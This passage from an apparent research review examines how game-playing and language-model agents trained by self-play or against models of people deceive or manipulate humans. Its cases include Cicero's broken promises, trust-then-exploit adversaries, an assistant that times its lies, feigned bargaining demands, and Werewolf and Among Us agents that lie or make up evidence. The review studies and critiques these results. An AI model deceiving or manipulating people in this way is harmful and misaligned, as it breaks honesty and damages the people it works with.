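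Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions. By that standard, the North Sea promise is hard to describe as anything but deception. But a few selected conversations can't show how often Cicero deceived other players, so they can't settle whether it was "largely honest." Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Experts checked its unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% to be consistent with the plan.

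Cicero's design also makes long-term scheming less likely than the example suggests. It evaluated messages only by their relation to the current turn's orders and had no model of how they would affect a relationship later. It recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it a minute later. The girlfriend excuse is probably an imitation of what human players write, since the planner dealt only with orders.

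But the parts together can produce deception without such a scheme. The planner chooses a hostile move, the language model writes the friendly messages people usually write, and the filter removes anything that would reveal the attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly treats Cicero's deception as an unplanned result of pursuing goals through dialogue in a game that penalizes players for revealing hostile plans. Self-play also shaped what Cicero told people, because the planner's orders and the filter's estimates both depend on what Cicero learned from self-play.

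The best evidence on frequency comes from Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. Players recorded their planned orders before negotiating, so the researchers could see when a suggestion changed someone's mind. Players also marked the incoming messages they thought were lies.

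| | Cicero's messages to people | People's messages to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Messages followed by a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient marked as a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero thus broke its word less often per message than people did and was about half as persuasive, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions were unreliable, and they correctly identified only five lies in messages between people.

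The lower rate of broken commitments is not very reassuring. Only about half of the cases the automatic detector flagged were real, and it missed about 30% of the broken commitments in the sample the researchers checked. It detected promises about particular moves but could miss a false offer of an alliance, which is close to the deception Park and colleagues describe. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per player as people did. Counting messages to everyone, the detector flagged nearly the same number of broken commitments per player, about 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

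The persuasion result may not apply to the 2022 league either. The players in the new games knew they were facing Cicero and could usually tell which players it controlled. Someone who knows a message comes from a program may be harder to persuade.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through tactics. It won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so equally skilled players in those seats would have won about 14. The number of centres is more informative. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with all seven powers, for example 6.9 to 1.1 as Turkey.

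They also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, allowing three of the seven to exchange messages. The most useful form of messaging added about 0.2 centres, which is within the margin of error, while playing France instead of a middling power added 2.8 centres. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how much Cicero's messages help with people, because copies already predict each other's moves well and messages have less to add.

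Cicero sometimes deceived people, but there is little evidence that it won mainly by deceiving them, and none that it was unusually good at deception. Its estimates of how good a position is can also protect people. A follow-up paper, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), uses them to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

### Language models at the board

General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, rewrote the description of the board so that even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match. Larger models played best. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) instead trains a language-model agent, which performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro when GPT-5.4 controlled the opponents. But winning against other models doesn't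 show that an agent can negotiate with people.

Success at Diplomacy may not even show that an agent can negotiate. Citing the Cicero study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) argues that Diplomacy is so complex that planning ability matters more than how players deal with each other. It proposes a simpler game of conquest in which alliances still form and dissolve but planning is easier.

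*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 human games, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may have more allies to talk to.

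The researchers then gave three language models 1,000 situations from these games and had them write the next message. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and a model specialized in mathematics and coding differed most. All three offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought the models closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies.

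Like Cicero's human prior, this training makes an agent's messages more familiar to people. It also selects for messages that came before a gain, whether or not the writer was honest. Li and colleagues didn't have the retrained models play full games, so it is unknown whether the more human style would help them win more centres or make people more likely to believe them.

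## Models of people used to exploit them

In Diplomacy, a model of human play helped agents work with people. A designer can also train an agent to exploit a model of human behavior, then test whether the same strategies work on real people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) did this in three simple tasks.

### An adversary trained on imitation people

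For each task, the researchers started with records of people's choices under ordinary conditions, using published data for the first task and collecting their own for the other two. They then trained a small recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of earlier events, so its prediction can depend on everything the person has done and seen so far.

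Next, they froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have been impractical with people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

In the first task, a person chooses 100 times between a left and a right square, and some choices earn a cent. Before each choice, the adversary sets whether each square will pay. Its goal is to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply put more rewards on the target.

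The network had learned from 484 people. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had shown no preference. The network had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the effect carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest the two groups may have differed. The adversary may also have created situations that were rare in the recordings, where the network predicts people less well. BRBot seems to have had a similar problem with its imitation network in Diplomacy.

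In simulated games, the adversary first rewards the target square repeatedly. Once the person is likely to choose the target, it puts rewards on the other square, where the person won't find them. Some people try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target. The adversary puts a reward on the other square just after they leave it.

People therefore see a misleading sample of the rewards that makes the target look better than it is. This fits the working definition of manipulation because it changes their choices by giving them a false belief. But the adversary controlled almost all of their evidence, which few real manipulators can do.

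In the second task, people press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The rare shape appears in 10% of 350 trials, and the adversary controls only the order. The adversary had practised on a network trained on data from 770 people, who made more mistakes with the rare shape later in the task, and it learned to show that shape more often toward the end. New participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, and the adversary exploits lapses of attention without giving anyone a false belief.

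The third task is a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person receives 20 units and can send some to the adversary. The experimenters triple whatever the person sends, and the adversary decides how much to return. For example, if the person sends 10, the adversary receives 30. If the adversary then returns 10, both players end the round with 20.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The selfish adversary earned significantly more from 209 new participants than random repayments had. It returned a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. The fair adversary significantly reduced the gap in earnings with 155 other participants. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the network.

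The selfish adversary builds trust and then takes advantage of it, much like an ordinary confidence trickster. It learned this strategy, which the researchers had not programmed, because people in the recordings generally sent more after a generous repayment.

### Exploitation needs information about the victim

An agent has to know a rock-paper-scissors player's habit to exploit it. It can learn the habit from watching the player, from recordings of similar people or from a designer who knows some psychology, but in pure self-play it can learn only from its copy.

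To test how much a change of victim matters, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of each option's reward and usually choose the option with the higher estimate. They then swapped the two adversaries' victims. The table shows how often the victim chose the target square. Both victims are networks, not people.

| Adversary trained to steer | Network imitating people | Network imitating Q-learning |
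|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning programs | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, found a similar pattern in simulations with reward sequences fixed in advance. The simulated victim chose the target 64% of the time when the sequence was designed for the right model of the victim, and 53% of the time when it was designed for the wrong one. Designing for the wrong model was no better than following a rule of thumb that used no model, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last and achieved 55%.

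But a designer can exploit people without fitting a model to their choices. Dan and Loewenstein organized a competition to find the best way of steering people in the two-option task. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem designed the winning program by hand, assuming that people like regularity, and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). The program first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth and fifth. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target.

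The 262 people who played against this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues reported. They earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 on average, and the others earned 24.6. A correct guess about human psychology worked about as well as an adversary trained on a fitted network, although the two studies tested different groups of people.

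### An assistant that learns when to lie

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used models of trust to attack teams of people. They had 75 students, in teams of three, answer 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. After discussing each question, every student divided influence points among the team's three members and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever had the right answer.

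For the first ten questions, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it planned its right and wrong answers to do as much damage as possible. A wrong answer could cost the team points immediately, but it also lowered the team's trust, making later wrong answers less effective. When the assistant lied, it backed the answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, provided that student was wrong this time.

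One version of the assistant predicted trust with a formula from psychology, based on how often each teammate had been right or wrong. The other used a neural network trained on how students had divided their points. The network predicted people's decisions better, and the assistant using it significantly lowered the teams' scores (p < 0.01). It also lowered them significantly more than the formula version did (p < 0.05). The formula version's effect was not significant (p = 0.12).

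These results support the idea that a better model of people makes an attack more effective. But the researchers measured damage by comparing scores before and after the attack began. Any assistant that started giving more wrong answers would probably have caused some of that damage, even without a model of trust.

### Steering a partner toward a better result

Influence can also help people. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents for the cooking game entirely from recordings of people playing together. The agents couldn't practise with anyone, even in simulation.

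The researchers changed the rewards so that people's usual habits would work poorly. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. Nobody in the recorded games had used a plate to draw a partner into delivering soup, but in some games a player had put a plate on a counter, and in others a player had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Training combined these pieces by working backward from the reward. A soup delivered by the human is valuable, so it is valuable for the human to hold a plate, and therefore for the agent to leave one nearby. In one test game, the agent left a plate near a person, who dropped an onion to serve the soup.

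In a second experiment, soups made only with tomatoes earned double. Here the agent also estimated its human partner's current plan from their recent moves. It blocked the way to the onions until the partner headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games in total with each agent in each kitchen. In the first experiment, teams scored higher with the influencing agent than with agents that imitated people or had trained with a self-play population. In the second, they scored highest with the agent that estimated its partner's plan. The researchers also paired the second set of agents with a program that always fetched onions. With this partner, all the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the best agent had succeeded with people by changing their behavior.

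The influence helped the human partners, at least in points, because both players shared the score. Neither leaving a plate in plain view nor blocking a path deceives anyone, although blocking changes what people do without giving them a reason. Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence "a double-edged sword", because an agent with the wrong objective could steer people toward worse results.

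### Chess with a missing piece

Chess programs easily beat people from the normal starting position, so for a closer match the program has to start at a disadvantage, such as missing a knight. If the program then assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, it evaluates every move as losing. To win, it needs to choose moves that people are likely to answer badly.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by self-play, first relied on a setting called Contempt, which makes it plan for a weaker opponent. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes additional training on games in which Leela started without a knight and played an engine that imitates strong human play. The retrained program played 18 unofficial games against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, again without a knight, and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. With the same handicap, Komodo Dragon,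 a leading chess engine without this training, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its matches against grandmasters.

The objectively strongest moves don't always work best here. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating and keeping tension matters much more, and that a program often has to accept an even worse position, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to get winning chances.

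The comparison doesn't show how much imitating human play contributed, because the engines and their opponents were different. The extra training also gave Leela practice with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that Leela's regular networks had sometimes played as if missing bishops were still on the board. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from understanding these positions better, which would help against any opponent.

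### Weaknesses that people and programs share

An agent in pure self-play can't learn to exploit a weakness that its copy doesn't have. If the copy does have the weakness, it learns to resist a trick once the trick starts to work, and the trick stops earning a reward. Dezfouli and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the network that imitated people.

But people and learning programs share some weaknesses. The adversary trained on Q-learning programs still raised the human-like network's choice of the target from 50% to 58.1%. This makes sense because people and Q-learning programs see only the rewards they collect in this task, so an adversary can mislead either by hiding rewards on the option they aren't choosing.

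Google DeepMind (2024) showed real people two slightly altered copies of the same picture, such as a vase. The alterations made an image classifier label one copy a cat and the other a truck. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the one the classifier had labeled a cat more often than chance, although they typically felt they were guessing.

Musaffar and colleagues found that attacks developed against people can also work on language models. They gave four models the records and chat logs from the trivia games and had them divide the influence points. The assistant's lies, which its planner had chosen to mislead people, significantly lowered the models' scores too. The two reasoning models lost the most, partly because they had done best before the attack.

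A copy can teach an agent to exploit people if the copy shares their weakness and keeps it during training. This is more plausible for language models, which learned from human writing, than for game programs. But the weakness may be stronger in the copy than in people. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes experiments with default options, suggestions and highlighting in a game originally designed for people. A nudge that reliably misleads a copy may therefore have little effect on a person.

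### Narrow tasks and people who adapt

Each of Dezfouli and colleagues' networks predicts behaviour in one task with only a few possible responses. Newer models cover more tasks. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tests recurrent networks on human choices in 23 tasks, and uses such networks to judge how closely language models behave like people. To do this, the networks have to predict how people would respond in situations that are rare or absent in the recordings, and an adversary's model would have to do the same.

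People also differ in how easily an adversary can steer them. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied the two-option task and the task with the rare shape. It found that people's behaviour before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they were. The 36% who resisted had started with almost no preference either way.

People are more likely to learn to resist when they can see what is happening. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, found that people playing rock-paper-scissors learned to exploit predictable computer opponents and played almost randomly against unexploitable ones. In the competition that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won, people's preference for the target grew during most of the 100 choices. They couldn't see the rewards they were missing, and each reward was worth only a cent, so they had little reason to investigate.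 The students in the trivia games saw the right answer after every question and came to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done significant damage.

Chess gives the clearest evidence that practice helps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first eligible titled player to win a 30-game series in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. In the first 300 games, with about three minutes per player, Leela scored more than 86% against strong players. The organizers then allowed an extra second per move. Leela's results got worse, but most players had also gained experience by then, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a losing record on his first day but eventually won the prize, finishing ahead 20 to 14. He said that many earlier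 one-minute games against a similar program had helped.

Even with much more time to think, a strong player may not win. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and Leela usually started without a rook. It concludes that a master can no longer count on winning with that advantage. The adversaries in the laboratory studies have not faced an expert who knows about the manipulation and can study it repeatedly.

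## Language models trained on games with themselves, then tested with people

Language models learn from human writing before they train on games, so self-play can build on conventions people already share. But a game's reward usually depends only on the result, so it doesn't keep the copies' language close to the way people talk.

### A bargainer that people walked away from

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that Liao and colleagues later adapted. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 bargaining conversations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network had no other training in English. It wrote fluently but compromised too easily.

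They then had a copy of this network practise against the original, rewarding the copy for the points it scored. They kept the original frozen because the messages drifted away from human language when both networks learned. They also mixed in more training on the human conversations. The copy's partner was therefore both an earlier version of itself and a stand-in for a human.

Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan during the game. Before sending a message, it drafts ten candidates, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. The table gives average scores out of 10, with a failed negotiation counting as zero.

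| Agent | Score with the imitator | Score with people | People's score | Games with people that ended in a deal | Score with people when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Trained | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitator with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Trained, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Training raised the agent's score with the imitator by 1.7 points and lowered its score with people by 0.4. Lewis and colleagues write that their trained agents outperform the imitator in negotiations with people, but this is true only of completed deals, not of average scores across all negotiations. The trained agent with planning earned more than the people it played, but slightly less than the imitator earned with people. The extortionate programs in the prisoner's dilemma had the same problem.

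The agents often repeated a demand in different words until the other side gave in. This worked better on the imitator than on people, who often preferred to leave with nothing. The agents also tended to start a message with "I agree" and then make a different offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, a message that starts this way often comes near the end, and the other player rarely keeps bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to expect the same response.

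People may also have had little to lose by refusing a deal. Lewis and colleagues paid people 15 cents per conversation for the original conversations, plus a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. If the test used the same terms, a person earned nothing extra by accepting a mediocre deal.

The study is best known for its conclusion that the agents "learnt to deceive". In one game, the trained agent with planning gets 5 points for each of two hats and nothing for the four books or the ball. It first asks for everything except the ball. When the person objects, it offers to take only the hats, and the person accepts. The agent gets its maximum of 10 points and the person gets 6.

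Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of agents feigning interest in a worthless item and then conceding it. They had told participants that their partners were human, so people had no special reason to be suspicious. But they don't report how often agents made these misleading offers, or whether the imitator made fewer. Such offers could also come from an agent that simply asks for too much, since it will sometimes ask for things it doesn't need. The examples show that an agent can produce a misleading offer without anyone programming it to, but they are weak evidence that training made such offers more common or that the offers helped against people.

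### Ten rounds with a general language model

Liao and colleagues started with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They gave it the rules but no sample conversations, because in early trials it copied whatever bargaining style the samples used. They trained it separately for the opposed, mixed and shared versions of the game.

For the mixed and shared versions, they invited 60 people to play and collected 1,175 conversations between people and the model at different stages of training. They paid 20 cents a point in the mixed version and 10 cents in the shared one, so walking away cost people money.

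| | With its own copy, before and after training | With people, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed version, average score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Mixed version, games that ended in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Shared version, average score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Shared version, games that ended in a deal | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The model trained only with itself, yet its score with people rose about sixfold in the mixed version of the game and 2.5-fold in the shared version, which is clear evidence of transfer.

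The untrained model played very badly, so it had a lot of room to improve. It invented items, got the values of its own items wrong and submitted claims that contradicted what it had just agreed to. In 22% of shared games between copies, it made five formatting errors in a row, which ended the game. After training, fewer than 1% of games contained any such error.

### More deals, but not better ones

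Liao and colleagues tested whether the model had also learned to bargain by calculating the correlation between the number of training rounds and its score in the mixed version. A positive correlation means that later versions of the model tended to score higher. They then repeated the calculation without the games that ended with no deal.

| Partner | Correlation, all games | Correlation, games with a deal |
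|---|---|---|
| Own copy | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| People | 0.29 | −0.04 |

Later versions of the model reached more deals with people but didn't get more out of each one, whereas completed deals between copies did improve. The scores cover both players, so whatever one copy takes from the other cancels out, and harder bargaining can't explain the improvement. The copies must have found trades that were better for the pair, and this skill didn't carry over to people.

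A weakness of this comparison is that the untrained model reached a deal in only 13% of mixed games with people, and these may have been the games where a good deal was easiest to find. If later versions also closed harder deals, their average per deal could stay flat even as their bargaining improved.

Liao and colleagues also counted efficient deals, in which neither player could have gained without the other losing. In mixed games with people, these rose from 8.9% to 49.0% of all games but fell from 67% to 64% of completed deals. The same objection applies to the share of completed deals, but neither measure suggests that the model had become a better negotiator with people.

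After training, the model reached a deal in 76.5% of mixed games with people, the same share as Lewis and colleagues' imitator before it practised against itself. The models' different starting points may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A model that can barely complete a deal gains a lot from learning how, while one that already can may instead learn to push harder, and people may then walk away.

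A small amount of human data had about the same effect as ten rounds of self-play. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games from the 2017 collection, and the model averaged 4.8 points with people in the mixed version. Two rounds of self-play then raised its average to 5.7.

### Did self-play make the model more dishonest?

Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the messages and claims in games between copies. It flagged any that misstated what an item was worth to the player, asked for more items than existed or contradicted an agreement. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed version and from 24% to 4% in the shared version. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' on 92 of 100 messages.

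Self-play therefore made the model's statements more accurate, even in a game where lying could have helped it. But the measure combines lies with mistakes, and an untrained model that invents items makes many mistakes, so a large drop in mistakes could hide a small increase in deliberate lying. The check would also miss the trick that Lewis and colleagues described, because a player who asks for four worthless books hasn't misstated their value, asked for something impossible or broken an agreement. And since the check covered only games between copies, it doesn't show how honest the model was with people.

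### Private habits in plain English

Liao and colleagues didn't run a full test with people on the strictly opposed version of the game because about 95% of the games in early trials ended without a deal. They instead had each version of the model play 100 games with GPT-4, and the model didn't improve.

One reason was that the copies had developed a private convention for their final claims. If two players agree that one will take three books and the other two hats, the first should claim "three books" and the second "two hats". The trained copies each learned to claim the other player's share instead. Their claims still add up, so the deal is valid. But a person will claim their own share, the model will claim the same items, and the deal will fail.

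Very few opposed games had produced a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that scored zero but ended in a valid deal. With so few examples, a habit that happened to work could become common in the model's play.

Failing to reach a deal can be sensible in this version. Both players then get zero, while any deal that benefits one player makes the other lose the same amount, so a careful player would refuse most offers. But the model had learned to make deals, and it failed to reach them with people because they didn't know its rule.

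The other versions showed milder signs of the same problem. In the shared version, the model's score with people peaked at 11.6 and started to fall before the tenth round. Its messages had also grown longer, and people sometimes didn't read them to the end. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues started with a model trained on mixed games that GPT-4 had played with itself. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, the model's score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. Its score with its copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so a developer who watched only those games would hardly have noticed the decline.

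Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play worked as well as it did because ten rounds were too few for the copies to adapt fully to each other. They also suggest that a language model can act as a varied population, since it learned from many writers and can take on different personas. They didn't test either explanation.

### Werewolf with six people

Werewolf gives players a much stronger reason to lie. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version in which two players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. Among the other five, the seer can check one player's identity each night and the doctor can protect one player. During the day, each survivor speaks once, and then they vote on whom to eliminate. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves. The werewolves win once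 they make up half of the survivors.

Language models can identify the right strategy and still not follow it. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors, it correctly concluded in all 100 games that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, an untrained agent tended to kill player 0 on the first night, a pattern that a doctor could learn to predict.

Xu and colleagues' agent separates inventing moves from choosing them. GPT-3.5 guesses everyone's role and proposes three different actions or statements, and a small separate network picks one. Only the small network learns from playing, so training can't make the messages drift away from English. (Cicero had a similar safeguard, because self-play trained its planning and not its dialogue.)

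The training combined self-play with a partner population. In every game, the learning network controlled four players. The other three used strategies from a pool that included the network's past versions and language models instructed to play in particular styles, such as that of a quiet werewolf or one who accuses others to create chaos.

In the main test with people, 140 participants played in groups of seven. Each group played ten games among themselves, ten with the trained agent in one seat, and ten with an untrained agent in one seat. The participants knew which player was the AI.

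| One player among six people | Win rate as a villager | Win rate as a werewolf | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person. Its advantage over the untrained agent is less certain, because the uncertainties in the table range from 5 to 8 percentage points. In games with six copies of the trained agent, the same comparison gave 50% and 42%. So the gain with people was about as large as the gain with copies, unlike in the 2017 bargaining study.

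The untrained agent also lacked the varied proposals, so training may not explain the whole difference. But in games against copies, varied proposals alone didn't help. An agent that had them but let GPT-3.5 choose among them won 61% of its games as a werewolf, the same as an agent without them. Adding the trained network raised this to 70%. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with people.

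A higher win rate as a werewolf doesn't show that the agent became a better liar either, because werewolves also win by choosing the right victims and voting well. In another test against copies, using the network only for votes and night actions raised the win rate as a werewolf from 61% to 66%. Using it for statements too raised the rate to 70%. Perhaps half of the gain therefore came from better statements, although these differences are close to the margins of error.

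Some of the better choices may have just avoided blunders. The agents sometimes accidentally revealed that they were werewolves, or claimed to be the doctor one day and to have no information the next. Xu and colleagues report that the trained network made these mistakes less common.

The agent could also lie well. In one game, it was the last to speak and nobody had claimed to be the seer, so it claimed the role and accused an innocent player. GPT-3.5 wrote this lie, presumably drawing on text about such games in its training data, and the small network only had to learn when such a lie was worth using. Self-play may therefore make a language model more effective at deception without teaching it new ways to deceive.

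The study by Xu and colleagues is the best evidence so far that training largely against copies and other models can help an agent in a game where it has to deceive people. They didn't measure what people believed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from deception.

### Crewmates who stopped talking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself on a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a small grid of rooms while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

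Winning or losing gives little information about whether a particular message helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added a reward for each message. They measured, before and after the message, how likely each surviving crewmate was to vote for the real imposter. If three crewmates' probabilities rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker receives 0.7. The imposter's reward has the opposite sign, so the imposter receives more when crewmates become less likely to vote for it.

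The crewmates also practised identifying the imposter. With both additions, they won about twice as often as crewmates trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Imposters trained against them learned to copy the way crewmates talk and to accuse their accusers, which sometimes worked. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games. All the players were models, so these results don't measure transfer to people.

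During development, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes adopted a rule of saying nothing and voting out anyone who spoke. The imposter didn't know the rule and kept talking, so the crewmates won nearly every game at first. They would also have voted out a human teammate who tried to help. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate from learning, so it never adopted the rule.

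They also penalized the model for departing from its original language, much as piKL penalizes a Diplomacy agent for departing from human moves. When the penalty was too weak, the discussions turned into random text after a few rounds. Starting with human language therefore doesn't stop copies from developing private conventions.

The crewmates, who are supposed to be the honest side, also made up evidence. Their reward depends on whether a message moves others toward the right suspect, and a false sighting can do this as well as a real one. Sarkar and colleagues don't know whether larger models would do the same, since a small model may misremember what it saw. Many of the messages were too crude to fool a person. In one sample game, two players each claim to be a third player.

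### When winning is the only reward

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested more widely whether models can learn such skills just by winning and losing, using six games with hidden roles or secrets. In each game, one player learned while fixed language models controlled the others. This isn't quite self-play, because the other players were neither current copies nor past versions of the learner.

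The learner earned 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it did not improve reliably. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden minority tries to sabotage missions, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it had started. The clearest success was in Secret Hitler, where the average ended at 0.63.

This is probably because the only feedback on a whole conversation is a single result. A player may tell a convincing lie and lose because a teammate voted badly, or make a foolish accusation and still win. Liao and colleagues' filtering method has the same limitation, which may be why their model learned to complete deals but not to bargain.

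Rewards for specific skills worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for identifying each player's hidden team in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In another task, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained model's message. Five different models learned to shift these votes in the direction they were rewarded for.

In the most manipulative task, the model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect them. The model chose a player who wasn't the werewolf and was rewarded when other language models voted for that player. All five models tested improved, though some only slightly. The one that improved most increased the chosen player's share of votes by 28.7% and its own team's win rate by 48%. A developer could use the same kind of reward with simulated listeners to train a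 persuasive model outside a game.

Zhang and colleagues trained all the villagers in full games of Werewolf, rewarding them for identifying roles and influencing votes. In the nine-player version, their win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. They also won 72% to 96% of their games against nine unfamiliar models playing the werewolves.

But all the villagers were copies of the same trained model. They may have relied partly on habits that only they shared, as the silent crewmates in Among Us did. Replacing some of the villagers with people would reveal whether they did, but changing the werewolves wouldn't.

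Tests against unfamiliar models are also common in research on bargaining. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares several self-play methods in two bargaining games and a game in which players try to trick each other into saying a secret word. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer that outscored a trillion-parameter model. The tests included sellers stronger than those the buyer had trained with and sellers instructed to be adversarial. Like cross-play, such tests can miss habits that language models share but people don't.

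People took part in Zhang and colleagues' study only as raters. They read transcripts of complete Werewolf games without knowing whether the villagers had been trained, and scored them from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall value. Some of the ratings may not have come from people. Zhang and colleagues write that invited participants supplied them, but also describe checking for overlap between the werewolves' models and the "evaluator model family".

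Even if every rater was human, these scores don't show that the model could persuade people. The raters saw everyone's roles and the villagers' private reasoning, so they were judging the quality of the play and couldn't be deceived themselves. Their ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.067). The trained villagers still repeated accusations and abruptly changed whom they suspected, and human opponents could learn to exploit both habits.

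## Simulated people as training partners and as targets

Training a language model through conversation takes more conversations than people can easily supply. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small persuader on 1,800 scenarios, with four conversations per scenario in each of two passes, or 14,400 conversations in total. Paying people for that many would be expensive, and a half-trained model might mislead or upset them, so developers often have another language model play the person.

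A simulated user can serve as a training partner, writing the replies a model learns from, or as a test target, writing the replies that determine the finished model's score. A poor simulator teaches the model the wrong skill in training and produces the wrong score in testing. If developers use the same simulator for both, the test can hide the problem, because a model that has only learned to handle the simulator's quirks will appear to have improved.

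A language model that is only told to act like a customer still writes much like other language models, including the one in training, so training against it is close to self-play. A simulator trained on real people's messages is more like the human proxies in Hanabi and the cooking game.

### Two practice partners for the same assistant

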